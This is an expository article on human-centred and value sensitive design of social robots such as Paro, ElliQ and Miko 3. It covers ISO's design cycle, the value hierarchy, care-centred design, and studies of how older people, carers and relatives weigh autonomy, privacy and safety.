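# Human-Centred Design of Social Robots and the Choice of Values

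## Social robots and human-centred design

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through social means such as speech, gaze, gesture or touch. Companies sell social robots as companions for older people, tutors and toys for children, and therapy aids. In human-centred design, designers start from the people a product affects and test each version with them. Social robotics adopted this approach fairly late. Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel (2023) recount in *Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* that in the field's early years, engineers mostly built robots from existing theory and brought in users only to check that the theory held.

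The word "robot" has no agreed definition. According to Nyholm (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*, researchers who define it usually mean a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that let it respond to those surroundings while performing a task. A robot vacuum cleaner meets that description, but it would be a social robot only if its makers also designed it to interact with people in interpersonal ways. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, Torras defines social robots more narrowly, as artificially intelligent machines with bodies that communicate with people to provide them with a service. This definition excludes on-screen avatars, which some writers include.

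Within this group, a socially assistive robot is one that helps people mainly through interaction, by reminding them, encouraging them or keeping them company, rather than through physical tasks such as lifting, washing or cooking.

### Three robots

Paro is a socially assistive robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. Its inventor, Shibata (2016), reports in *Therapeutic Seal Robot* that it weighs 2.7 kg and has 12 touch sensors, three microphones, two light sensors and a posture sensor. Seven actuators move the neck, fins and eyelids under artificial fur. Paro does not talk, but its software learns names and actions, according to Japan Spotlight's *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"* (2007). It was inspired by animal therapy, which is hard to offer in many institutions because real animals can trigger allergies, bite, spread infections and conflict with house rules. AIST, the Japanese research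 institute that developed Paro, chose a seal because it reasoned that few people have daily contact with seals and so would find the differences between robot and animal less odd than in a mechanical cat or dog (AIST, 2004). Paro went on sale in Japan in 2005, and the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a medical device in 2009, according to *PARO*, a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA.

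ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics for older people who live alone, resembles a small desk lamp mounted beside a touch screen. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), two of whom are from the company, note in *Building a companion* that the designers deliberately left out a face. The head swivels, nods and lights up instead. Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ starts conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Forget Gen Z* that it can light up and speak when its user enters the room, suggest stretching exercises or give a reminder about medication. Approved relatives can send messages and make video calls through it. The subscription starts at $40 a month plus a $250 initiation fee, though AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* gives the monthly price as $60. Some public agencies supply the robot free.

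Miko 3 is a talking robot for children aged five and over. SuperParent (2022), which tested it, described it as 8.67 inches (22 cm) tall, with three wheels and a 4.46-inch touch screen for a face. Children address it by saying "Hello Miko". The manufacturer, Miko, sells it for $199 as a child's "New Favorite Playmate". According to Miko's specifications, it has a wide-angle camera with a shutter, two microphones with a mute button, and a range sensor. Parents can make video calls through the robot, and its software can learn to recognise faces. Miko 3 fits the term "socially assistive" less well than the other two do, since it is partly a tutor and partly a toy.

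Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed what talking robots can say and remember. In *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026), Intuition Robotics says it has replaced ElliQ's pre-programmed conversational routines with several language models and a store of details from earlier conversations. One user told AARP that the robot knows her cat is called Una. The company also says that ElliQ can use a chat about a trip to the market to calculate a score for how well a person copes with everyday tasks, and that Medicaid (the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes) or a long-term care provider can receive the score. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), an assessment that included Miko 3, describes AI toys in general as physical products with voice-based chatbots inside. A companion chatbot, which is built to sustain a personal relationship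 with its user, may therefore run on a phone or inside a robot.

### Why people treat robots as someone

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A child who says that her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphising the bear. Adults do it too, even with very little evidence. Nyholm cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people saw social meaning in the movements of geometric figures.

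A robot gives people far more cues than a moving triangle does. It shares the room with its user, moves on its own, and may speak, gesture or make facial expressions. Nyholm, drawing on work by Maartje de Graaf and Kate Darling, links all of these features to people's readiness to respond to a robot as if it were human. Roboticists use this knowledge to make interaction smoother, giving robots displays of happiness or anger and even introverted or extraverted personalities.

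People can anthropomorphise robots that look nothing like humans, as several studies reviewed in Boch and Thomas's *Human-robot dynamics* show. In one comparison the paper describes, by Li and colleagues in 2010, participants liked animal-like robots better than machine-like ones, but there was no significant difference between animal-like and human-like designs. The way a robot is introduced also affects how people treat it, even when its body stays the same. In 2015 Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, with a mallet. People hesitated more when the experimenters had first introduced the toy with a name and a short life story.

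This helps explain how some people talk about ElliQ, a lamp-like robot without a face. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has used it for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that one feels foolish at first, and then "it's like you have somebody living with you". One contented user in a business magazine is only an anecdote, and leaving out the face may have weakened the effect, but it plainly did not remove it. Torras concludes that a robot can influence people more than a phone or a smart watch can, because its physical presence is more persuasive and a mobile robot can follow its user around.

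### The human-centred design cycle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standard for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), in 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) reproduces the text unchanged. The standard applies to all interactive systems, from vending machines to mobile phones, and requires any team that adopts the approach to carry out four activities.

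The team begins by identifying the context of use, which includes the users and other stakeholders, their goals and tasks, and the technical, physical, social and cultural surroundings. For a robot that gives medicine reminders, this would mean finding out who takes the tablets, how well they hear, and who else is likely to be in the room.

Next, the team specifies testable user requirements. ISO gives the example that 90 per cent of a telephone system's intended users can divert a call to voice mail. A comparable requirement for the robot might be that nine users in ten can postpone a reminder by speaking to it.

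The team then produces a design, starting with sketches and rough mock-ups and moving to working prototypes. According to the standard, a team that spends heavily on a detailed prototype early on can become reluctant to change it.

The fourth activity is evaluation. Users try the design, specialists may inspect it against guidelines, and the team keeps monitoring the product once people are using it. Based on the findings, the designers return to whichever earlier activity needs correcting. This repetition is unavoidable because many needs emerge only when people see a proposed solution.

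The team does all this to raise usability, which ISO defines as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they spend in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

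Under this definition, usability covers more than ease of use. Emotional responses count towards satisfaction, so a robot that its owner is pleased to come home to is, to that extent, more usable. The definition also takes the goals as given, so somebody has to specify them before anyone can measure how well the robot serves them.

### Values, needs and preferences

A value is what a person or group considers important in life, such as privacy, safety or independence. Schmiedel and colleagues distinguish values from the user needs that designers usually study, which mostly concern what a robot should do and how people will use it. For example, an older man may need to take a pill at eight in the morning and prefer a chime to a spoken reminder. Both may reflect the value he places on running his own life. That value outlasts the need and the preference, and it also bears on decisions he has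 not yet thought about, such as whether the robot should tell his doctor when he skips a dose.

The line between needs and values is not perfectly clear, since Schmiedel and colleagues also describe values as subconscious needs that the members of a group share. But the distinction is useful in practice, because a team can satisfy every stated need and preference and still build something that violates what its users care about most. On their reading, user-centred work on robots has mainly explored needs. One response is value sensitive design, a method for identifying people's values and building them into a technology.

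A robot embodies values even if no one has asked about them. Schmiedel and colleagues give the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot that SoftBank sold to businesses. Its developers gave it rounded edges for safety, few components to keep it affordable, and large manga-style eyes to make it look pleasant. Those were the manufacturer's priorities, and it is unclear how far Pepper's users shared them.

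Autonomy, a person's ability to make and act on their own decisions, is a value that comes up constantly in arguments about robots in the home. (Engineers also use the word in a different sense, calling a robot autonomous when it runs unaided.) Torras gives the example of a robot that monitors someone's health, whose usefulness has to be balanced against that person's right to control their own life, including the right to refuse treatment. How far carers should follow the person's wishes may depend on the person's state of mind, which is difficult to judge and changes over time.

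### What the cycle leaves open

A stakeholder is anyone affected by a robot. Direct stakeholders use it, while indirect ones, such as visitors, are affected without using it. ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to include people other than users, and its definition of a stakeholder covers any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, including the manufacturer. The standard also defines "user" broadly, as anyone who operates a system, uses its output or maintains it. A relative in another city who reads a robot's reports is therefore a user, as is the person the reports describe.

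With so many people at the centre, conflict is likely. According to the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, user requirements can contradict one another and those of other stakeholders. Its brief guidance is that teams should resolve the conflicts, record their reasons and the weight they gave to each factor, and go back to the relevant stakeholders if necessary. Its example is a clash between accuracy and speed. The guidance does not rank one person's interests above another's. Resolving conflicts is also only a recommendation ("should" in ISO's usage), while the four activities are a requirement ("shall").

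A standard that has to serve both banking systems and toys could hardly specify whose privacy outweighs whose peace of mind. The standard does include human well-being, accessibility and the avoidance of harm among the purposes of human-centred design, but it also includes competitive advantage and requires teams to state user requirements in relation to the "business objectives of the system". This leaves open Torras's question of who decides which habits and values a robot will instil in its user, and for whose benefit. A man on a diet might set his robot to distract him from eating between meals, but a company could use much the same programming to raise its profits.

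In this invented case, Joan is 82 and lives alone. Her daughter Claire, who lives three hours away, buys her a companion robot that starts conversations, remembers what Joan tells it and can send Claire updates. Claire pays a monthly fee, so the manufacturer earns money as long as the robot stays switched on in Joan's kitchen. Joan enjoys its company in the mornings but does not want Claire to hear about every bad night. On Thursdays her neighbour Peter comes for coffee and talks about his illness within range of the microphones, and nobody has asked whether he minds.

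Each part of the case has a real counterpart. Berlinger and colleagues report that ElliQ's developers debated whether a caregiver who has paid for the robot should have a claim on the user's data, a question the company took up in its code of ethics. As for Peter, the American children's advocacy group Fairplay warns in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that talking toys may overhear private family conversations and record visiting children whose parents have not consented.

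Suppose the manufacturer follows ISO's cycle conscientiously. Its researchers interview everyone, including Peter. Claire asks for an alert whenever her mother misses a tablet, and Joan asks that the robot tell nobody anything unless she agrees. The engineers could build either version, test it with dozens of mothers and daughters, and refine the wording of the messages until the robot scored well on effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for the specified goals. But those scores would not measure whether the engineers were right to choose Claire's goal or Joan's.

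## How a value becomes a design requirement

Value sensitive design is a procedure for openly making choices, like the one between Claire's goal and Joan's, that an engineer would otherwise make by default. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it for computer systems, and other researchers have since applied it to energy networks, mobile phones and robots. They assume that a technology's effects on people depend on both how its makers designed it and how others use it. Van de Poel (2024) warns in *Design for values* that people can sincerely find it important to treat others differently because of their race or age, so a team should examine the values it hears about before building them in. Critics object that the method does not settle whose values are right. It does give a team a way to turn a value such as "privacy" into something an engineer can build and test.

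### Three investigations

Friedman's method has a conceptual, an empirical and a technical part. A team can carry them out in sequence, in parallel or iteratively.

In the conceptual investigation, the team starts with a description of the planned product and its setting, along with the relevant philosophy. From these it lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, lists values with working definitions, and makes a first note of where those values may clash. Friedman and colleagues offer a list of 13 values for information systems, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and calmness. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, see weaknesses both in such lists and in asking stakeholders from scratch. A list can omit something that matters in a particular place, but stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, and the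 team may never find some of the people it should ask. The moral theory designers use also matters. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, concluded that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology.

In the empirical investigation, the team studies how the people concerned understand and rank the values on its provisional list. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports such a study for a robot meant to remind nursing-home residents of therapy appointments and guide them to the right room. The researchers interviewed 23 residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. They first asked open questions about what mattered at each stage of the trip, both as staff handled it at the time and as a robot might, which let people raise values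 the researchers had not foreseen. Then they laid out 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked each person to pick the three most important for each task and explain why. The cards already reflected the researchers' judgement, since the researchers had merged "right to equality" and "freedom from bias" into "fairness" and dropped environmental sustainability as irrelevant.

In the technical investigation, designers study which values existing hardware and software support or obstruct, and then look for a design that supports those values better. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a project by Kim and colleagues on a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom, where a camera is useful but unwelcome. After hearing from carers and medical staff, the developers designed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints and does not store the camera data.

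Schmiedel and colleagues arrange the investigations in three "waves", in which a team identifies values, embeds them in the robot and evaluates the result with stakeholders. They give three reasons why an evaluation may go badly, each of which sends the team back to a different point. Suppose a robot announces in front of guests that Joan has missed her tablets. If the team built it for safety but Joan cares most about dignity, the team chose the wrong value and has to return to the stakeholders. If the team aimed at dignity but specified only a polite tone of voice, the requirement is wrong. If it specified silence in company but the software fails to detect the guests, the implementation is at fault. According to Schmiedel and colleagues, published projects seldom return to earlier steps in this way, partly because nobody had explained how.

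### From a value to a pass or fail test

Van de Poel's *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013) proposed the value hierarchy, the usual tool for turning values into specifications. Values are at the top. Below them are norms, which set out what designers should do or avoid for the sake of a value in a given setting. At the bottom are design requirements, which are specific enough to build and check. IoF2020's guide to the method, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, uses autonomy as an example. One norm would be not to steer users' decisions, and one requirement would be that the system always shows the different options available. A team can also work upwards from an existing feature by asking what it is for. For example, the mute button on Miko 3 serves privacy, though mainly that of the family, who know where the button is.

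Before moving down the hierarchy, the team has to decide what it means by the value. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, others should not have the information at all. If it is control, people should decide who gets which information and for what purpose. The third conception, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow only where the norms of the situation allow, as when a patient tells a doctor something that an employer should not hear. Applied to the visitors in Joan's kitchen, the three lead to different robots:

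| Conception of privacy | Norm | Possible microphone requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Do not collect what visitors say | A switch cuts the power to the microphones before a visitor comes in |
| Control | Let each visitor decide | The robot explains what it records and stays muted until the visitor agrees |
| Contextual integrity | Do not pass on what visitors tell Joan | The robot stops storing and sending sound when a second person speaks |

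Suppose the team chooses contextual integrity, so that what Peter says over coffee should go no further than it would have gone without the robot. A full requirement, with invented details and numbers, might then read: "Within two seconds of a second person starting to speak, the robot must stop storing sound, stop sending it out of the house, show an amber light, and stay in that state until Joan ends it." To test this, engineers furnish a room as a kitchen and ask pairs of volunteers to hold 100 conversations there, one to four metres from the robot and sometimes with the kettle on. They then search the robot's memory and network traffic for the visitors' words. The robot passes if at least 98 of the conversations leave no trace beyond the first two seconds.

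That test is clear, but no layer can be deduced from the one above it, as IoF2020 points out. The team started from privacy and so gave safety less weight. If Joan forgets to end the quiet state after Peter leaves, the robot may miss a call for help. Contextual integrity also requires somebody to decide what is fitting. Peter might be mortified if Claire heard about his illness, or he might be grateful for a lift to the hospital. The norm also depends on how "visitor" is defined, including whether the district nurse or Claire counts as one.

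Choosing the numbers also involves judgement. Two seconds is long enough for someone to say "it's cancer". The robot must analyse Peter's voice to notice a second speaker, which a team committed to secrecy would have ruled out. A pass mark of 98 per cent would allow about one leaked conversation in a year of Thursdays, even if the robot did as well at home as in the laboratory. The result also depends on whether any of the volunteers spoke very quietly or had slurred speech after a stroke. An engineer could make all these choices in an afternoon without noticing that any of them were moral decisions. The hierarchy is useful in practice because it puts these decisions on paper, where Joan and Peter could dispute them.

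### Care-centred value sensitive design

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe thought that value sensitive design needed a firmer commitment about which values matter, at least in care. She took that commitment from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who depend on one another. Her main source is the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into stages, each with its own value. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* lists these as attentiveness for caring about someone, responsibility for caring for them, competence for giving care, and responsiveness for receiving it.

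*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* applies van Wynsberghe's work to robots for older people and gives her definitions of four values. Attentiveness is the carer's capacity to recognise what the other person needs. Responsibility is the carer's concern with meeting that need, and competence is the ability to meet it. The fourth value, reciprocity, belongs to the person receiving care, who guides the carer by reacting to what the carer does. Zhong and Schmiedel note that van Wynsberghe departs from Tronto here by stressing the two-way relationship over the response alone.

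These values are one of five components that designers have to examine. KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of van Wynsberghe's slides, gives examples of each:

- **Context:** a hospital and even the particular ward, a nursing home, or a private home.
- **Practice:** the activity itself, such as lifting, bathing, feeding or social interaction.
- **Actors:** for example nurse and patient, relative and patient, or the patient alone.
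- **Type of robot:** one that enhances a carer's abilities, assists with the task, or replaces the carer in it.
- **Manifestation of care values:** how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity show themselves in the practice.

Context and practice are considered before the robot because both affect how people interpret and rank the values. Competence in feeding someone, for example, includes waiting until they have swallowed.

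Landuyt (2026) sets out a six-step procedure in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*. Researchers observe the care practice without a robot and analyse the values and responsibilities in it. They then describe the robot and analyse the practice again with the robot included. Finally, they compare the two analyses and recommend a design, a redesign or a policy.

Van Wynsberghe illustrates this with the lifting of patients. RIBA, described in *Motion Analysis and Tactile-Based Impedance Control of the Chest Holder*, is a robot that carries a person from bed to wheelchair in two humanlike arms. CareJack, described in *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care*, is an exoskeleton, a powered support that the nurse wears. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2016), Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue that lifting can be a practice in which the nurse makes eye contact, builds trust and assesses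 how the patient is doing, as well as a way to move a body from one place to another. If only the move matters, either machine will do, and the choice depends on safety, speed and cost.

On that view the exoskeleton has an advantage. The nurse still has her hands on the patient, so she can notice a wince (attentiveness) and slow down when he asks her to (reciprocity), while the motors supply the strength she lacks (competence). She also remains responsible if he slips. When a robot does the lifting alone, someone has to provide for each of these separately, or they are lost. Competence still matters a lot, because moving patients is a direct cause of disabling injuries among carers. Van Wynsberghe does not conclude that either machine is always better. University of Twente's *designing robots with care* quotes her as saying that designers must reassess each case. A patient who is ashamed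 to be handled by a stranger might well prefer the robot.

Engineers are still working on the same problem. Kurata, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch*, built a lifting aid in which two cables take the weight while the carer touches the patient directly. The device detects what the carer intends from changes in cable tension. Four physiotherapists and eight people without experience tried it on a dummy. An experiment of this kind can measure competence but not reciprocity, because a dummy can't respond to the carer, for example by asking them to slow down.

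The method also has a limited scope. For van Wynsberghe, a care practice must respond to a need rather than a want, and must involve reciprocity. *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe 2016) therefore requires designers outside healthcare to show that their robot is part of such a practice. A robot that reminds Joan about her tablets could qualify, but Miko 3 as a playmate probably would not. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* raises a different problem, which is that the list of care values is closed and leaves privacy and efficiency in the background. This is awkward when a robot has microphones and belongs to a company outside the relationship between carer and patient.

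### Two alternatives

Umbrello and van de Poel extend value sensitive design to systems that learn. Such a system may change after its designers have finished with it, in ways they may not understand, and can then stop embodying the values they built in. An ElliQ running on language models could pass every test before it is sold and behave differently after an update. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want the team to keep monitoring the product throughout its working life and redesign it if necessary.

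They also sort values into three groups. Values to promote, such as good health and well-being, come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Values to respect come from a European Union expert group on AI: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people can understand the system, and somebody is accountable for it). Other values emerge from the particular context and its stakeholders. They translate the values to respect into requirements by using as norms the seven factors from *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), one of which concerns privacy protection and consent.

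Designers try to achieve a promoted value as far as possible, but they treat a respected value as a constraint that every acceptable design must meet. If Joan's companionship is something to promote and Peter's privacy is something to respect, no amount of extra companionship can justify recording him. A team that treated privacy as something to promote could accept a robot that recorded him a little less. Zhong and Schmiedel object that context-specific values play only a subordinate role in this scheme.

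*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* applies the three groups to PHAROS 2.0, a socially assistive robot that recommends exercises to older people at home and checks their performance with a camera. The analysis identifies real problems, including databases of health information and the danger that users feel healthier than they are. But the prototype already existed, as did the German coronavirus app that Umbrello and van de Poel use as their example. Both cases show that the scheme can organise a critique, but neither the robot nor the app was designed with it.

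Integrative Social Robotics, which the philosopher Johanna Seibt and colleagues developed, starts earlier, with whether to build the robot at all. In the usual arrangement, according to Seibt, in *Integrative Social Robotics*, researchers find out what robots can do and ethicists consider afterwards what they should do. She wants a single team to treat the two questions together. *Educational Requirements for Positive Social Robotics* sets out five principles for doing so:

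- The product is a social interaction, not an object.
- Experts from every relevant discipline, including the humanities, take part from beginning to end.
- The team describes each interaction from the viewpoints of both participants and an outside observer.
- Stakeholders keep giving feedback after the robot's arrival, until a new normality has formed.
- Values come first. Seibt makes this concrete in a rule she calls the Non-Replacement Maxim, which limits robots to "what humans should but cannot do".

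In a more exact version of the maxim, humans should do the thing relative to some value but cannot do it relative to some constraint. Seibt's example is a robot that helps nursing-home residents call their families. The home cannot offer continuous human help, and the robot increases residents' autonomy. A resident may value this autonomy more than some lost contact with staff, provided that her family also plans to visit in person. A more ambitious team would look for applications that add something valuable without such a loss. Seibt suggests conflict mediation through a genderless robot. Human mediators cannot avoid giving cues about their own gender, and early research indicates that the robot may help people resolve gender-charged disputes.

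This is the most demanding of the approaches, and the only one with a general rule for rejecting a project. Its weak point is the word "cannot". Claire cannot have breakfast with her mother every day because she lives three hours away, whereas a nursing home that "cannot" provide constant company is limited by a budget that somebody chose. If any shortage of money counts as a constraint, the maxim will permit almost every robot a care provider wants to buy. Seibt leaves the specification to joint deliberation among the stakeholders, so the rule's strictness depends on who takes part and how freely they can speak.

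### What gets lost, and whether the products are better

Landuyt's thesis examines in unusual detail what happens to care values inside an engineering team. Landuyt worked at the robotics company Heemskerk Innovative Technology on software to move PAL Robotics' wheeled robot Tiago through corridors where it would meet patients and staff. Interviews with 19 engineers and carers showed that the two professions used the same words differently. For example, one group used "responsiveness" in a social sense, while the other used it in a yes-or-no sense.

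To get the values into software, Landuyt needed quantities that a computer could handle. Coming within 0.45 metres of a person counted as an intrusion. Responsiveness became smooth movement, measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The navigation software generated 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second and gave each path τ a cost:

J(τ) = w_goal · C_goal + w_safe · C_obs + w_social · C_momentum

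The three C terms are penalties for failing to make progress towards the destination, for getting too close to obstacles, and for confusing people by switching sides while passing them. The weights w determine how much each penalty counts. Raising w_goal relative to w_social makes the robot more likely to confuse a patient in order to arrive sooner. Setting the weights is therefore a decision about values, and Landuyt found that such decisions enter the software as arbitrary constants when there is no method for discussing them.

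Even a sensible proxy leaves out much of the value. A robot that moves smoothly past a crying patient, half a metre away, scores perfectly on distance and jerk, but nobody would call it attentive. Developers also tend to neglect aims they can't measure. One engineer told Landuyt about patients' experience: "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account". When Landuyt showed two styles of navigation to 20 patients, carers and managers, they judged the same behaviour safe in a hospital but rude in a care home, so a measure of courtesy that works in one setting may not work in another.

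Landuyt also noticed that van Wynsberghe's six steps go straight from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no step for building it, which is when engineers choose the weights. This may help explain why few people have used the method in full. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed the method, despite its wide acclaim. Landuyt's later attempt covered one navigation module at one company. The engineers said that the new tools helped them structure what they already knew, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about whether patients were better off.

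The evidence for value sensitive design in general is not much stronger. Van de Poel, who is sympathetic to it, finds few good examples of projects that pursued several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated. Most work has concentrated on the early stages, such as eliciting and specifying values. Design also cannot determine everything that happens later. For example, Joan might cover the robot with a tea towel, or Claire might persuade her to leave the recording on.

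To test the method convincingly, researchers would give several teams the same brief, have only some of them use the method, and compare the robots after a year in people's homes. They would need an agreed way to measure whether a robot protects privacy or supports autonomy, but van de Poel writes that there is not yet a good way to check whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He is also sure that design will never resolve every problem of privacy, safety or ethics, so he suggests the phrase "design for privacy" instead of "privacy by design".

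## What users, carers and bystanders say they value

Most researchers have tried to find out which values people want a robot to respect by asking them in interviews, focus groups and workshops. The participants mostly want the older person to make the final decision, but many make an exception when somebody could get badly hurt. Carers and relatives often want to know more than the older person wants to tell them. It is unclear how far these answers can be relied on, because most participants had never lived with a robot.

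### Autonomy first, except after a fall

In 2014 the ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed six values for robots that help frail older people keep living at home: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They use "independence" to mean acting on one's choices without much help from others, and "enablement" to mean gaining or regaining everyday abilities, such as walking to the kitchen. These values can conflict even within one person. A woman who orders her robot to bring every drink exercises her autonomy but may lose the strength to fetch a drink herself. Sorell and Draper argued that autonomy should override the other values in such conflicts.

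To find out whether potential users would agree, Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, analysed 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups were made up of older people, some of relatives and friends who cared for an older person, and some of paid carers. They discussed four fictional people who each had a Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions to walk, then tells her nurse that she is moving more. Frank, 89, resists his daughter's plan to have the robot introduce him to an online fishing forum. Nina, 70, is so rude to people that her robot is programmed to withhold help until she says please. Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. His daughters-in-law want it to report every fall and want the poker site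 blocked.

Participants in all three kinds of group looked for a compromise before taking sides. If they could not find one, the older people tended to think the user's wishes should prevail. Relatives and friends relied on persuasion, accepting that it might fail. Paid carers were less willing to give way. One imagined telling Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he let the robot alert them.

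The exception was falls, where the predominant view in every focus group was that the robot should summon help even if Louis had told it not to. Most participants would give him time to get up first and let him choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it called. They were more tolerant of his poker playing. Many thought it reasonable to limit his stakes to keep him out of debt, but they did not think relatives should be able to stop him just because he was spending their inheritance.

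In the invented case above, Joan asked for a robot that would tell nobody anything without her consent. Most of these participants would not have let the robot keep silent if she were lying on the kitchen floor, but they might have let her choose Peter rather than Claire as the person to call. They were also uneasy about relatives seeing health information, though few minded a doctor or nurse using it for treatment.

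Draper and Sorell conclude that autonomy generally keeps its priority, but that safety may matter more than they had supposed. The safety finding is the more convincing of the two because it went against their own argument. The support for the six values is weaker, because they wrote the cases to bring those values into conflict and then searched the transcripts for passages that matched them. They acknowledge that the cases almost certainly biased the results.

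### A robot escort in a Swiss nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel asked only about their therapy escort robot in one Swiss nursing home, which let them go into much more detail. Besides reminding and guiding residents, the robot would take assignments from staff, find each resident, keep in contact with her on the way and hand her over to the therapist. The researchers interviewed 23 people for 30 to 45 minutes each: eight carers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders. They also held two 90-minute focus groups, one mainly for staff and one in which three residents watched a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

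Interviewees chose every one of the 14 values on the researchers' cards at least once. Their answers yielded eight more: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality, perceived control, humour (which a bystander added) and mindfulness (which a carer added). Some of these 22 values overlap. Zhong and Schmiedel also use "care", for instance, as a heading for empathy, courtesy, calmness and several others.

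Interviewees mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy much further down. The robot needs competence at every stage, because it has to find the right resident, match her walking speed and take her to the right room, and people said they could not trust it otherwise. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that autonomy came up less because it becomes an issue mainly when a resident refuses to go. The counts therefore partly reflect how many stages of the job each value applies to. They probably also reflect the sample, since 13 of the 23 interviewees were staff. Every group put autonomy first when it conflicted with getting a resident to therapy, so a designer who ranked the values by number of mentions would have got that case wrong.

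The interviews and focus groups brought out four conflicts, and Zhong and Schmiedel propose a design for each:

| Situation | What people wanted | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | Staff, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to encourage her before giving up; residents did not ask for this | The robot explains the benefits, accepts a refusal and notifies staff |
| A resident wants to walk back alone | Residents wanted the choice; carers feared accidents and having to search for people | The robot negotiates, accepts her decision and notifies staff |
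| The robot makes small talk | Residents seemed willing to let it know their hobbies and old jobs; relatives did not want it to have family information | It talks about current events, takes up personal topics only if she does, and steers away from sensitive ones |
| A resident seems unwell | Staff wanted a report; residents expected confidentiality | The robot asks for her consent before telling staff |

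One relative said that when a resident refuses therapy, the robot "should motivate but not decide." People disagreed more about the walk back. One resident did not want to have to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A carer replied, in effect, that some residents cannot judge the danger and that safety has to come first. The groups also meant different things by respect. For residents it included accepting their decisions, but two relatives thought the robot also needed some authority, or residents might not follow it.

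The relatives objected to giving the robot family information, and their objection is the best evidence in the study for interviewing people who will never use the robot. A team that had spoken only to residents might well have loaded their children's names and troubles into the software to make conversation friendlier. Peter, whose illness comes up over coffee in Joan's kitchen, is in a similar position to those relatives. One bystander suggested that the robot should learn about a resident only from what she tells it, because it would be irritating if the robot knew where she lived before she had told it.

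All four designs leave the final decision to the resident, but they are inconsistent about what staff may hear. The robot would need the resident's consent to report that she feels ill, yet it would report her refusal of therapy without asking. Knowing that the therapist will be told straight away may make it harder for her to refuse. Zhong and Schmiedel leave it to later work to turn the values into features and test them. A member of the care staff sat in on the residents' focus group, and people who depend on staff every day may hesitate to say in front of one that they would like staff to know less. However, the researchers also interviewed residents individually.

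Carers also leaned towards monitoring in Kim and colleagues' study of the bathroom camera, as Zhong and Schmiedel describe it. When an older person asked for the filming to stop, medical staff wanted to respect the request, but carers thought they had to observe to do their job, even if that meant some loss of dignity for the person. The two groups made similar decisions about someone who ignored the robot's reminders to take medicine, so they did not disagree about autonomy in general.

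### Asking experts

Some researchers have consulted experts before, or instead of, the robot's intended users. For *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (2025), Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues held a 70-minute workshop about a robot for people with an intense fear of social situations. The eight participants were mainly academic researchers who develop and study technology for mental health care. They read about Tim, a fictional PhD student who rehearses job interviews and conference questions with a robot while sensors track his voice, posture and face. They then worked in two groups, writing risks, benefits and design ideas on sticky notes, and each had four votes to mark the most important.

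One group asked how a robot could imitate different personalities, or a roomful of people, while keeping the exercise safe. The other wanted the robot to teach specific skills, not to monitor. Participants in both groups wrote notes about the danger of relying on the robot too much. Privacy received a middling rating and shame a low one. From the notes and votes, Poprcova and colleagues derived values such as adaptivity, efficacy, coping confidence and technological independence.

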